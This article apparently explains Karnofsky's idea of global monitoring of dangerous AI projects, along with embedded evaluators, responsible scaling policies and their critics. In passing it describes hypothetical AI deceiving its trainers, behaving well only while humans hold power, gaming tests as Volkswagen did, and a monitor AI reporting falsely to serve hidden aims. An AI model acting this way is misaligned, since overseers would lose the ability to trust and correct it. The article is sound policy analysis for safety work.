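# Global monitoring in Holden Karnofsky's account of the AI deployment problem

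## The deployment problem and Karnofsky's six kinds of action

Global monitoring is one of six kinds of action that Holden Karnofsky proposed in *Racing through a minefield* (2022) for keeping the world safe while many companies and governments race to build powerful AI. He used the term for worldwide, state-led efforts to identify and prevent dangerous AI projects. The other five are alignment, threat assessment, avoiding races, selective information sharing and defensive deployment. All six address what he called the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and deploy powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to deploying their own.

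Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He has worked at the AI company Anthropic since January 2025, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). He published the post on 22 December 2022 on his personal blog, Cold Takes. In *About (+highlights)*, he explains that he chose the blog's name because he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them. The post later became a reading in the AI Safety Fundamentals governance course, and TYPE III AUDIO has a recording of it.

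### The premises

Karnofsky assumed three things in the post, all of which he had argued for elsewhere. The first was that transformative AI could arrive this century. He had in mind systems able to automate essentially everything people do to advance science and technology, which could bring radical change much sooner than most people expect. In *AI Timelines* (2021), he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

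The methods behind those figures gave quite different results. A survey of AI researchers implied about 20% by 2036 and 70% by 2100. A calculation based on little more than how long people had been trying to build such AI and how much they had invested gave 8% and 20% for the same years. Many of the underlying reports came from Open Philanthropy itself. Outside experts reviewed most of them, but Karnofsky conceded that there was no established field of experts to check his conclusion. The case for planning monitoring early doesn't depend much on the exact date. An international inspection system would presumably take years to build, so a one-in-ten chance by 2036 was already a reason in 2022 to start thinking about one.

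He also assumed that such AI could be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers did not intend. Developers train AI largely by trial and error, rewarding whatever looks good to the people or programs that judge it. When the judges are confused or misinformed, they reward the wrong answer and may unintentionally train the system to deceive them. Karnofsky thought that powerful enough systems could emerge from this process with aims that conflict with humanity's. Even without superhuman intelligence, they could win by copying themselves until they outnumbered people. In *Cold Takes on AI*, his guide to the blog's posts on the subject, he concluded that a country cannot think only about building AI before its rivals do, because a hasty winner could cause a catastrophe for everyone, including itself.

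The remaining premise is that the danger could be hard to measure, and it is the one that makes most trouble for monitoring. Car makers can crash test cars and learn roughly what would happen on the road. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* Karnofsky gave four reasons why AI may not allow this, and named each after an analogy:

- The Lance Armstrong problem. Developers retrain a system and then catch it deceiving them less often. They cannot easily tell whether it has become more honest or better at hiding, as Armstrong, the cyclist, hid his doping for years.
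- The King Lear problem. Good behaviour while humans hold the power is weak evidence about behaviour once the AI could take it.
- The lab mice problem. Systems weaker than humans may be unable to show the behaviour that researchers most need to study, such as skilled manipulation.
- The first contact problem. Nobody has any experience of systems far more capable than people.

Karnofsky illustrated the King Lear problem with Volkswagen, which programmed engines to control their emissions fully only during laboratory tests. He guessed that regulators had caught the company by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the device operated. Neither method works well for AI, because nobody can responsibly test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to disempower humanity, and the inner workings of AI systems were (and to a large extent remain) hard to read. An inspector with full access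 to an AI project would face the same difficulty as its developers.

### The dilemma, the minefield and containment

Given these premises, a company with good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year faces two risks. If it goes ahead, it may deploy a misaligned system that passed every test the company could devise, which Karnofsky calls action risk. If it holds back, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system, which he calls inaction risk.

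The dilemma depends on all of its premises. If misalignment were not a danger, this particular reason for going slowly would disappear. If misalignment were easy to measure, the company could show a failed test to its rivals and to governments, and many of them would presumably stop voluntarily. If transformative AI were centuries away, researchers would have plenty of time to settle the matter. Even a company that builds AI that is both powerful and safe still has to worry about what everyone else is building.

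Karnofsky therefore compares the situation to a race through a minefield. Each racer hopes to be ahead of the others, but anyone who moves too quickly can set off a mine big enough to endanger all of them. This shared danger provides most of the case for monitoring. A reckless runner in a real minefield mainly endangers himself, but here he endangers everyone, so the others have a reason to watch him and, if necessary, hold him back.

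Karnofsky divides the actors in the AI race into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who do not, though he admits that this is a simplification. In his account, success requires that at any given time the cautious actors collectively have the power to contain the incautious ones. They can do this by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI, or by stopping the AI from causing a catastrophe after it is deployed. Global monitoring mainly helps prevent deployment. Karnofsky does not think cautious actors could contain the incautious by abstaining from AI themselves, because the incautious would then probably end up with the more powerful systems, leaving the cautious without the means to contain them.

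### The five companions of monitoring

Alignment is technical work to reduce the risk that AI is misaligned, which corresponds to charting a safe path through the minefield. One of Karnofsky's examples is to have some AI systems supervise and criticise others, while taking special care that the systems cannot coordinate against humans. A monitor depends heavily on this work because, if nobody knows how to build a powerful system safely, it can only tell a project to stop. A company with billions at stake will resist that much harder than an order to adopt a method that already works. Monitoring helps alignment mostly by giving researchers more time, and Karnofsky thought that even partial monitoring, which missed some projects, could provide some. A monitor with enough authority could also spread good methods by requiring every project above a given level of capability to do as well in safety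 tests as the best known techniques allow.

Threat assessment would supply those tests by measuring how dangerous AI systems are and demonstrating it to others. Researchers might deliberately train a system to show some dangerous pattern of behaviour, while keeping it too weak to do real harm, and then see whether their methods detect the pattern. In 2022 this was mostly a hope. In the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky described work on such "model organisms" as concrete engineering, in which people can tell whether they have solved the problem they set themselves. This is progress on the Lance Armstrong problem more than on the King Lear problem.

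Without tests, a monitor would have to judge projects by their size or reputation. Tests would also let it leave harmless projects alone. Karnofsky said a finding of low danger would be useful because it would let cautious actors move ahead with less agonising. Monitoring in turn gives threat assessment evidence about projects whose owners would not volunteer to be studied.

Avoiding races means reducing the competitive pressure on AI companies to move quickly. Karnofsky imagines two companies that would each like to move slowly but fear that the other will not. They could make a deal, which might range from sharing safety information to merging. Such a deal helps a monitor, because companies under less pressure have less reason to hide what they are doing. Monitoring probably helps the deal even more, because each company wants to know that its partner is keeping the deal and that no outsider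 is using the pause to overtake them both. The two companies cannot ensure the latter on their own.

Karnofsky has since lost much of his faith in this picture. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the AI race is not fundamentally a coordination problem, because too many of the players do not want to slow down. They do not believe in the risks, or perhaps do not care about them. If Anthropic dropped out, he argued, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry, he still expected only a slight slowdown. The 2022 post already included incautious actors, so this is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. But it affects how the six actions fit together, because a deal between companies works only on those who want one. Monitoring, at least in its strong, state-backed form, was always meant for the others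 too, so it becomes more important when there are fewer willing partners.

Selective information sharing means deciding what to tell whom, so that incautious actors do not catch up. Karnofsky would share safety techniques widely, be more careful about sharing impressive demonstrations of what AI can do, and not share a model's weights at all. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them has more or less stolen the AI. Theft also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor may have approved the careful company that trained the system and know nothing of the thief who now runs it. A monitor also needs companies to give it information they keep from their rivals, which makes it an attractive target for spies. Karnofsky left open how to decide who is cautious enough to be told things. A monitor can offer an answer, since an inspector's findings would be a better guide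 than a company's account of itself.

The remaining kind of action in Karnofsky's account is defensive deployment, or staying ahead in the race. Cautious actors hold back AI that might cause a catastrophe, but urgently deploy systems they are confident are safe, to help against other actors' dangerous systems. Anthropic did something close to this in April 2026, when it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for coding, so that they could repair important software before attackers had AI of similar strength. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May, and the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, disclosing and patching them. The project was also an example of selective sharing, since Anthropic offered the model only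 as a "gated research preview".

Defensive deployment could supply a monitor with tools, such as AI that searches for signs of dangerous projects around the world. It also offers some protection against whatever the monitor misses. The extent of that protection depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Karnofsky allowed that dangerous systems might do catastrophic damage even if safe ones had several times the resources. In that case defence would not be enough, and somebody would have to stop nearly every dangerous deployment before it happened.

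A cautious leader may also lack the time to be cautious. Karnofsky's analysis used a hypothetical company, Magma, that could delay deployment by six months to two years without a competitor overtaking it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) reads Anthropic's strategy as a race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, followed by a pause in which it uses its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that estimate is roughly right, Anthropic would have much less time for caution than Magma, and some outside check on its competitors would be more valuable. Karnofsky warned that any developer can easily conclude that its own systems are safer and should be deployed first. That warning applies to Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, and 80,000 Hours notes that her stake in the company makes it impossible for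 others to see him as independent.

### Two borderline cases

The categories overlap, and two examples help to show where monitoring begins.

Karnofsky suggests that two companies could agree to let each other's AI systems monitor their projects for signs of risk, ideally with systems designed to pass on only the relevant information. He introduces this as a way of avoiding races, and it fits better there than under global monitoring, although he says AI could also serve large voluntary monitoring schemes of the same sort. No state is involved, the arrangement covers only two projects, and neither company can do anything about a third that never signed. It would become global monitoring if governments took it over and extended it to developers who had not agreed to it. Governments might not be able to do that, but a technique for monitoring projects without learning trade secrets would be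 useful either way.

The closest example so far is more modest. Engadget reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* that the two rivals tested each other's publicly available models and shared the results. Anthropic looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and support for human misuse, among other things. This was threat assessment across company lines, but a monitor would most want to see the systems that a company has not yet released.

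Suppose a company publishes a demonstration of dangerous behaviour in its own AI, such as a model that finds and exploits security holes without being asked. Making the demonstration is threat assessment. Deciding whether to publish it is a question of selective information sharing, because the evidence that alarms a government may also lead a less careful developer to build something similar. Karnofsky expected many such cases to require hard judgment calls. Neither step is monitoring, since the company has not found or stopped anyone else's project. But the demonstration might greatly help monitoring later, by giving inspectors something specific to test for and politicians a reason to pay for inspectors.

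### Why the market will not do it

Karnofsky does not expect ordinary commercial incentives to produce any of this. Companies do have a commercial reason to make AI safe, since customers do not want AI that lies to them or wrecks their files, and he grants that companies will train out the bad behaviour they can see. But he is concerned that AI can be safe enough to sell long before it is safe enough to trust with real power. For example, a system that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave would be a good product until then. Closing the gap may take more effort, and effort of a different kind.

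The other actions run into similar trouble. A commercial firm usually wants reasonable protection against hackers, which is much less than it would need to withstand a well-resourced state. Rivals who agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, and shareholders could sue a standard corporation that kept a profitable system off the market for the good of humanity. It is also hard to think of a customer who would pay a company to monitor an unrelated AI project in a distant country.

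In one example, Karnofsky supposes that the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, so that a safe, powerful system takes only about 10% more effort than a dangerous one. He still found the situation "pretty nerve-wracking", because many different players might try to build such systems and any of them might skip the extra effort. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if twenty developers each independently have a 95% chance of putting in the extra effort, the chance that all of them do so is about 36%. If each developer's chance is 99%, there is still roughly an 18% chance that at least one does not.

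One response is to make safety even less burdensome, which is a large part of what Karnofsky now hopes a company like Anthropic can do. He told 80,000 Hours that a developer who acts skillfully can get very large benefits for a very small "safety tax", and that competitors may then copy the measures. He also thinks that responsible companies can gain an advantage in recruiting, which would push others to improve. CA23, a critical source, lends this some support by accepting that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Commercial incentives can therefore help, but they do not influence a developer who sees no risk and feels no pressure. In the same interview, Karnofsky said he could see no way to an actually low level of risk without government policy that holds everyone to the same rules.

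## What global monitoring means, who would do it and how it would be enforced

Global monitoring, as Karnofsky described it in 2022, would let cautious actors learn of every case in which someone is building a dangerous AI system, and stop the project. Neither ability is much use without the other. If a government finds a dangerous project but can't stop it, it can only issue warnings and strengthen its defences. Without a way to tell which projects are dangerous, it has to restrict everybody, including developers who pose no threat.

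Karnofsky wanted monitoring to catch people who build dangerous systems unwittingly as well as those who do it on purpose. This is harder than catching only deliberate violators, because a company that wrongly believes its system is safe will probably give inspectors wrong answers in good faith.

Karnofsky thought that reliable monitoring could remove most of the threat, and that even partial monitoring could buy time, though perhaps not much. His *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) includes a comment from the researcher Carl Shulman that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, might grow fourfold or more each year. A developer who evades the rules with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources could then pose the danger the leaders pose now within about two years, because two years of fourfold growth multiply its resources by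 sixteen. Limiting that developer to a sixty-fourth would take much more monitoring effort and gain only one more year.

Shulman contrasted this with the campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, which cut adoption of both by more than half. But the countries that kept planting the crops did not end up growing all the world's food a few years later. He still thought an extra three, six or twelve months would be worth having, since researchers might use them to get alignment working. The value of partial monitoring therefore depends heavily on what alignment researchers achieve during the delay.

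### Magma and the IAIA

To work out who might do the monitoring, Karnofsky added a second hypothetical actor, the International AI Agency (IAIA), to his scenario about Magma, the leading AI company. The IAIA, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, tracks transformative AI projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed agency. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and the IAIA both act well and trust each other, which he admitted was a fairly rosy picture. Without that trust, Magma might avoid relying on the agency, and the agency might treat Magma as an adversary.

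Ideally, the IAIA would know how far along every major project is, how strong the case is that it is close to something dangerous, and what alignment measures and safety tests the developer is using. Karnofsky counted AI that merely speeds up AI research as potentially dangerous, since it could soon lead to transformative AI. Most of the information the IAIA would want is inside companies, in test results and researchers' heads, so satellites and spies would have trouble collecting it without help.

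The IAIA's gentlest tools would be conversation and public statements. It could offer rewards, such as an endorsement that helps a company recruit, and look for deals that benefit two companies at once. If a company failed to comply with audits or took inadequate safety measures, the agency could recommend that governments penalise it or shut it down. With a regulatory framework behind it, the agency could order the penalty or shutdown itself.

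Karnofsky mostly pictured an agency without fixed rules for how to respond to particular events. It would rely mainly on informal legitimacy. It would attract the best experts and argue its recommendations well, so governments would come to feel that they should follow those recommendations by default. It could also have formal powers. For example, Congress might authorise the executive branch in advance to act on the agency's recommendations.

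This design makes sense because if nobody can measure misalignment reliably, nobody can write a rule that triggers on it, and the agency will have to use judgement. But this kind of legitimacy works worst on governments that do not believe in the risk, and it would be easy to lose. If the agency closed a project worth billions and turned out to be wrong, governments might not listen to it again. It might also get little credit for being right, since a catastrophe that never happened leaves little evidence.

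The agency's work would change over three phases, though Karnofsky expected the boundaries to be fuzzy. Phase 1 would last until somebody has AI that is both transformative and reliably aligned. During it, the IAIA would in effect try to get other developers to behave like Magma by monitoring their projects, pressing them to improve their safety and security, and sharing safety research that any developer can use.

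Phase 2 begins when Magma has a safe AI system but less careful developers could still deploy dangerous ones. The IAIA can then use safe AI in its own work. With enough authority, it could require organisations to let in "monitor AIs", which would look for misaligned systems and perhaps obstruct them, although Karnofsky thought the details could be tough to work out. AI could also help check that developers are keeping agreements about safety tests. States might get access to Magma's products only in return for letting the IAIA monitor projects on their territory and shut down those that break the rules.

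The agency would then depend on the leading company for the tools it uses to inspect that company. A monitor AI with hidden aims could also report whatever served those aims. Karnofsky thought alignment would need continued work because more capable systems bring new alignment problems, so the IAIA would have to keep checking its own tools as well.

By Phase 3 the risk of misaligned AI has fallen very low worldwide, and the main danger is people using obedient AI to seize power. If its mandate allowed, the IAIA might try to broker a peaceful compromise over how to govern the world. That job is very different from inspecting laboratories, and governments seem very unlikely to give both to the same body.

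### Monitoring by consent: METR at Anthropic

Karnofsky noted that a nonprofit IAIA could monitor companies only with their permission and help. One such arrangement has existed since October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it now gives a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator of advanced AI models, much the same access as its own staff. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic cannot veto it. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain predefined kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls under them.

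Anthropic compares the team to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team does not normally see customer data, legally privileged communications or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says it withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies and might leak it, and because it usually has little bearing on risk.

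Two METR reports from 5 November show what evaluators can learn when a company cooperates. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research probably explained most of the speed-up. If effective compute sped up to the same extent, Shulman's two years of delay would shrink to one. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An IAIA would exist to make findings like these, which an outsider could hardly have made without internal data.

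But readers have to take much of this on trust. The terms of the acceleration assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report because the missing information could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The refusal fits Karnofsky's principle of selective information sharing reasonably well. But it also means a private nonprofit has seen evidence that a parliamentary committee cannot see, which is close to the reverse of state-led monitoring.

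METR also has no power to stop a project. A month before Anthropic announced the access, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to contradict Anthropic about the threshold is some evidence against the charge that the two are too close. The point about authority is harder to rebut, since Anthropic invited METR in and no law requires the company to keep it there. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

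Monitoring by consent also reaches only the developers who agree to it, and a truly incautious developer need not invite anyone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match Anthropic's offer, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this without being forced, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Even if every company invited assessors, no one would automatically get the overall view that the IAIA needs. For example, 春夏冬 reports that METR has to wall off its team at Anthropic from the rest of its own staff.

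More authority would not remove every weakness in monitoring. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control.

### Drastic measures

Karnofsky reserved "drastic measures" for when suppressing dangerous AI worldwide seems imperative and gentler measures would not be enough. The IAIA could then advise governments, or order them if it had enough authority, to suppress AI development or deployment by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and a credible threat of military intervention.

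Karnofsky's model for global monitoring was the way the United States deals with nuclear proliferation. The United States watches other states, without their permission, for signs that they are developing nuclear weapons, and it may respond with anything from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare or a military attack. Karnofsky suggested that it could take a similar approach to AI projects that use huge amounts of computing power and have volunteered no information about their safety practices. He acknowledged that governments might have to act on limited information.

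The analogy is good evidence that powerful states will go to these lengths over a danger they take seriously. It is weaker evidence that the methods work, since North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after years of American pressure. An enrichment plant is also easier to recognise than a dangerous training run, which may look harmless from outside. The countries best placed to build transformative AI include the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. A threat to attack either would be less credible and much more dangerous than a threat to a country still trying to build its first bomb.

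In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky argued that the difficulty of negotiating treaties does not make international standards hopeless. The United States has enforced various things on other countries without treaties or permission, through soft power, threats and cyberwarfare, and he thought it could do quite a lot of this if the stakes were high. This is plausible for small and medium-sized countries but much less so for China. It also does not help with an incautious project inside the United States, which would have to regulate its own companies first.

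### Objections and replies

A government that hears that world-changing AI is close may decide to build it before its rivals do, a worry Karnofsky himself raised. He wanted people with strong existing relationships in key governments to make the case for intervention, so that officials would not simply conclude that they should deploy the most advanced AI first. This might help, but governments will still have an incentive to race.

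Past efforts to suppress dangerous technologies are only partly reassuring. Karnofsky pointed out that governments have suppressed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. But the major nuclear powers have mostly tried to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Chlorofluorocarbons had little military value, and industry found substitutes. It is hard to name a major power that has given up something as useful to its army and its economy as AI seems likely to be.

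Karnofsky's best answer is that he is asking others to give up only AI that might act against its owner. A state gains little from a weapon it cannot control. But the state has to believe that it cannot control the AI, and the evidence may be ambiguous enough for a government that wants to go ahead to persuade itself that it can.

Partial enforcement might also slow down careful, law-abiding developers while others overtake them, which Karnofsky called a serious risk in the *Playbook*. He hoped that less cautious companies would have trouble attracting talented staff and customers, which would slow them too or push them to adopt standards. His argument works for a start-up in California but does little to address the risk from a military laboratory, which has no customers.

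Enforcement would also put power in a few hands. Karnofsky said that he wanted safe technology to be widely available, with the same governments in charge of the same populations. But he also considered giving governments highly advanced surveillance, weapons and persuasion techniques to suppress dangerous projects, all of which could help a regime stay in power permanently. He hoped that powerful systems would end up under governments that would not use them for totalitarian ends, and conceded that misuse had received much less study than misalignment. He also assumed that the IAIA is a good actor, which set aside the question of who would restrain it if it were not.

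The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, object to this approach. They call it non-proliferation, meaning any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They doubt that it is feasible, because knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, states can easily afford to train them, and governments would have to adopt ever more draconian surveillance as training became cheaper. They also think it makes society brittle. If everyone relies on a few approved models, one flaw affects everyone, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping a model's weights secret will also neglect its other defences, leaving it exposed if the weights leak.

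Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They would harden critical infrastructure, give defenders good AI tools, protect whistleblowers and divide oversight among several regulators. They too want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. So they could accept much of the first half of Karnofsky's definition, learning what is going on. They object mainly to the power to stop projects.

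Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor roles long before anyone trusts it with important ones, which would give society a chance to recover. Karnofsky's King Lear problem is a direct objection, since a deceptive system would behave well in minor roles. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that deception is an engineering problem, and that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internals. A METR review from October 2026 gives Karnofsky some support. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. If that is right, the risk may grow as the models improve.

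Both positions depend partly on facts that nobody yet knows. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that non-proliferation would look appealing, and possibly necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence. Karnofsky wanted safe AI to help harden society, and considered drastic measures in case such defences fail. Resilience is the better approach if defenders can repair most damage, but it would be a poor one if a single misaligned system could take control permanently.

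### What Karnofsky asked for at the time

Although Karnofsky contemplated military threats, his requests were modest. He thought work towards something like the IAIA should arguably have started by 2022, but he did not want anyone to push for an actual regulatory body yet. He wanted people to develop frameworks for judging how dangerous an AI system is and for monitoring AI projects globally, covering the technology, logistics and politics of monitoring. He also wanted to train people who could gather information from several AI companies, turn it into something useful for governments, and earn the trust of both.

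Karnofsky's main concrete suggestion to governments in 2023 was to invest in intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. Governments would need to know if a rival was close to deploying dangerous AI, and also if it was not, so that they did not start racing out of paranoia. He also suggested that they hire people who understood the largest risks, fund alignment research, help secure AI companies against theft, and keep open the option of monitoring and regulation later.

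He was nervous about most of the other things governments might do. Too little was known about the situations they would face, and he considered governments "stickier" than companies because they have a much harder time getting rid of rules that no longer make sense. He also feared that they would treat AI mainly as a competition with other countries and too little as a shared danger. Such a government might use a new AI agency to speed up its own projects, so creating one too early could do more harm than having none.

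Waiting is also risky, because governments may still be holding off on commitments when transformative AI arrives. One reader despaired of the world's ability to do global monitoring competently, and asked whether it would be better to improve institutions in general, for example through prediction markets. Karnofsky replied that such reforms might well come too late for AI. He preferred to work out which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then look for institutional changes that would help people act on them.

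## From company promises to enforceable rules

In the 2022 post, Karnofsky imagined that researchers would first develop a reasonable set of tests for whether an AI system might be dangerous. The leading companies would then promise not to build or deploy a system that failed them. Newer companies would feel soft pressure to promise the same, because refusing would put off employees and investors. Eventually governments would write similar principles into regulations and treaties that a monitor could enforce.

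Karnofsky thought the promises mattered because they would be awkward to break. Once a company had publicly ruled out deploying a dangerous system, people there who later wanted to deploy one would find it hard to do so. His example was Google's 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons. Google removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025.

### Standards and monitoring

Karnofsky uses "standards and monitoring" to mean safety requirements and the means of checking and enforcing them. He used the phrase in passing in the 2022 post. In 2023, in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he made standards and monitoring one of four main ways to reduce the risk and described what a small success and a large one might look like.

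The small success is a makeshift, voluntary standard that several top companies say they will follow. It might, for example, cover any AI that seems able to replicate itself in the wild, which Karnofsky took to mean making thousands of copies of itself, controlling tens of millions of dollars and surviving an attempt by a few private companies to shut it down. A developer could not deploy such a system, or train a much larger one, without strong evidence of security and alignment. It would have outsiders try to break into its computers, publish its reasons for thinking the AI aligned, and invite comments. Companies could evade the standard by choosing a lenient auditor, and one that abandoned it would only have to disclose that it had done so. Karnofsky still expected major benefits, because the standard would make careless scaling more of a nuisance and create a large financial reward for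 anyone with a good approach to alignment.

In the large-success scenario, the people who write the standards, design the tests and audit the companies grow into a profession. When a government decides to regulate, it hires them and copies their methods. Official auditors have a lot of discretion to declare systems unsafe, and the United States enforces the standards abroad. Building dangerous AI is still possible, but it is difficult and risky enough to slow everyone down.

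By December 2026 the world had something close to the small success and a few pieces of the large one.

### Tests and the grey zone

In Karnofsky's 2022 version of the promise, companies would not deploy a system that was dangerous according to a test. In his 2023 version, in *What AI companies can do today to help*, they would not deploy a system unless they could convincingly demonstrate that it was safe. The two versions have the same effect if the tests give clear results. If the results are unclear, a company may deploy the system under the first version but not under the second.

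The tests have not given clear answers. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, which include measures to stop its models from helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. It did so because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that more than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this situation the "grey zone" and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough that raising an alarm would persuade governments.

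Weapons advice is probably one of the easier dangers to test, because researchers can compare people who have an AI's help with people who don't. They cannot run a similar trial to find out whether an AI would seize power if it had a real chance, so the grey zone for misalignment is likely to be wider.

A monitor that relied on these tests would often have to report that the results were inconclusive, and the law would have to specify what happens then. For governments, Karnofsky proposes a system loosely modelled on American drug regulation, in which developers must make the case that risks are low. He would still put the burden of proof on developers if a government could impose it on all of them, but he no longer thinks that one company should impose it on itself.

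### Responsible scaling policies

In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR to develop and pitch responsible scaling policies (RSPs), promises in which a company states what safeguards its AI's capabilities require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Karnofsky had seen this kind of soft pressure work before, when Open Philanthropy funded campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs. He told 80,000 Hours that ten protesters could be enough to win a pledge, and that companies had kept perhaps half or more of their pledges. But he added that the method works only where the measure is cheap for the company, and giving up a lead in frontier AI is expensive.

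Anthropic's original RSP did contain an expensive promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But there were always exceptions. When METR first described RSPs, it suggested that a company might continue if its competitors' scaling was unacceptably dangerous, provided it admitted that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". Its second version let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

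Anthropic dropped the pause in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 safeguards, but it now only recommends, for the whole industry, security good enough to stop state-backed thieves from stealing model weights. In place of the old promise, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says are not hard commitments. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if others were lax, and now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

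Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. His main reason was that the old promise would soon be impossible to keep. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would need protection from state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to provide that in time without pausing, potentially for years. Some competitors would welcome a pause by Anthropic alone as an opportunity, and in the grey zone it would also look like a false alarm. He accepts that pausing alone might be right in some future situation, but does not think anyone can specify that situation well enough to promise a pause now.

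Karnofsky also thought the promise was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have greatly damaged the company, so it was under enormous pressure to find that the model had not. He felt that pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His remedy was to remove the penalty for finding that a model had crossed a threshold. The pressure is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company do the testing.

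The new arrangement had an early test in November 2026, when Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Under the old policy, as Karnofsky understood it, this finding would have required Anthropic to secure its weights against states or stop. Version 3.0 instead requires it to pursue the relevant goals in its own Roadmap. Karnofsky can fairly say that Anthropic found it easier to be honest under the new policy, though his critics can say that this is because honesty now commits it to very little.

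### The critics, and whether Karnofsky changed his mind

Much of the criticism concerns what Anthropic gained from the promise while it lasted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, telling a sceptic that the company's conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound them to a mast. He agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks the company should still answer for breaking a promise that helped it win support.

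Habryka also doubts one of the successes Karnofsky credits to the old policy. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would never have made its models so hard to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden help) without a public commitment that got many busy departments working on the problem. Habryka estimates, after admittedly only a few hours' thought, that someone could still jailbreak almost any model with about ten hours of effort. If he is right, the commitment changed what the company worked on but did little to stop a determined attacker.

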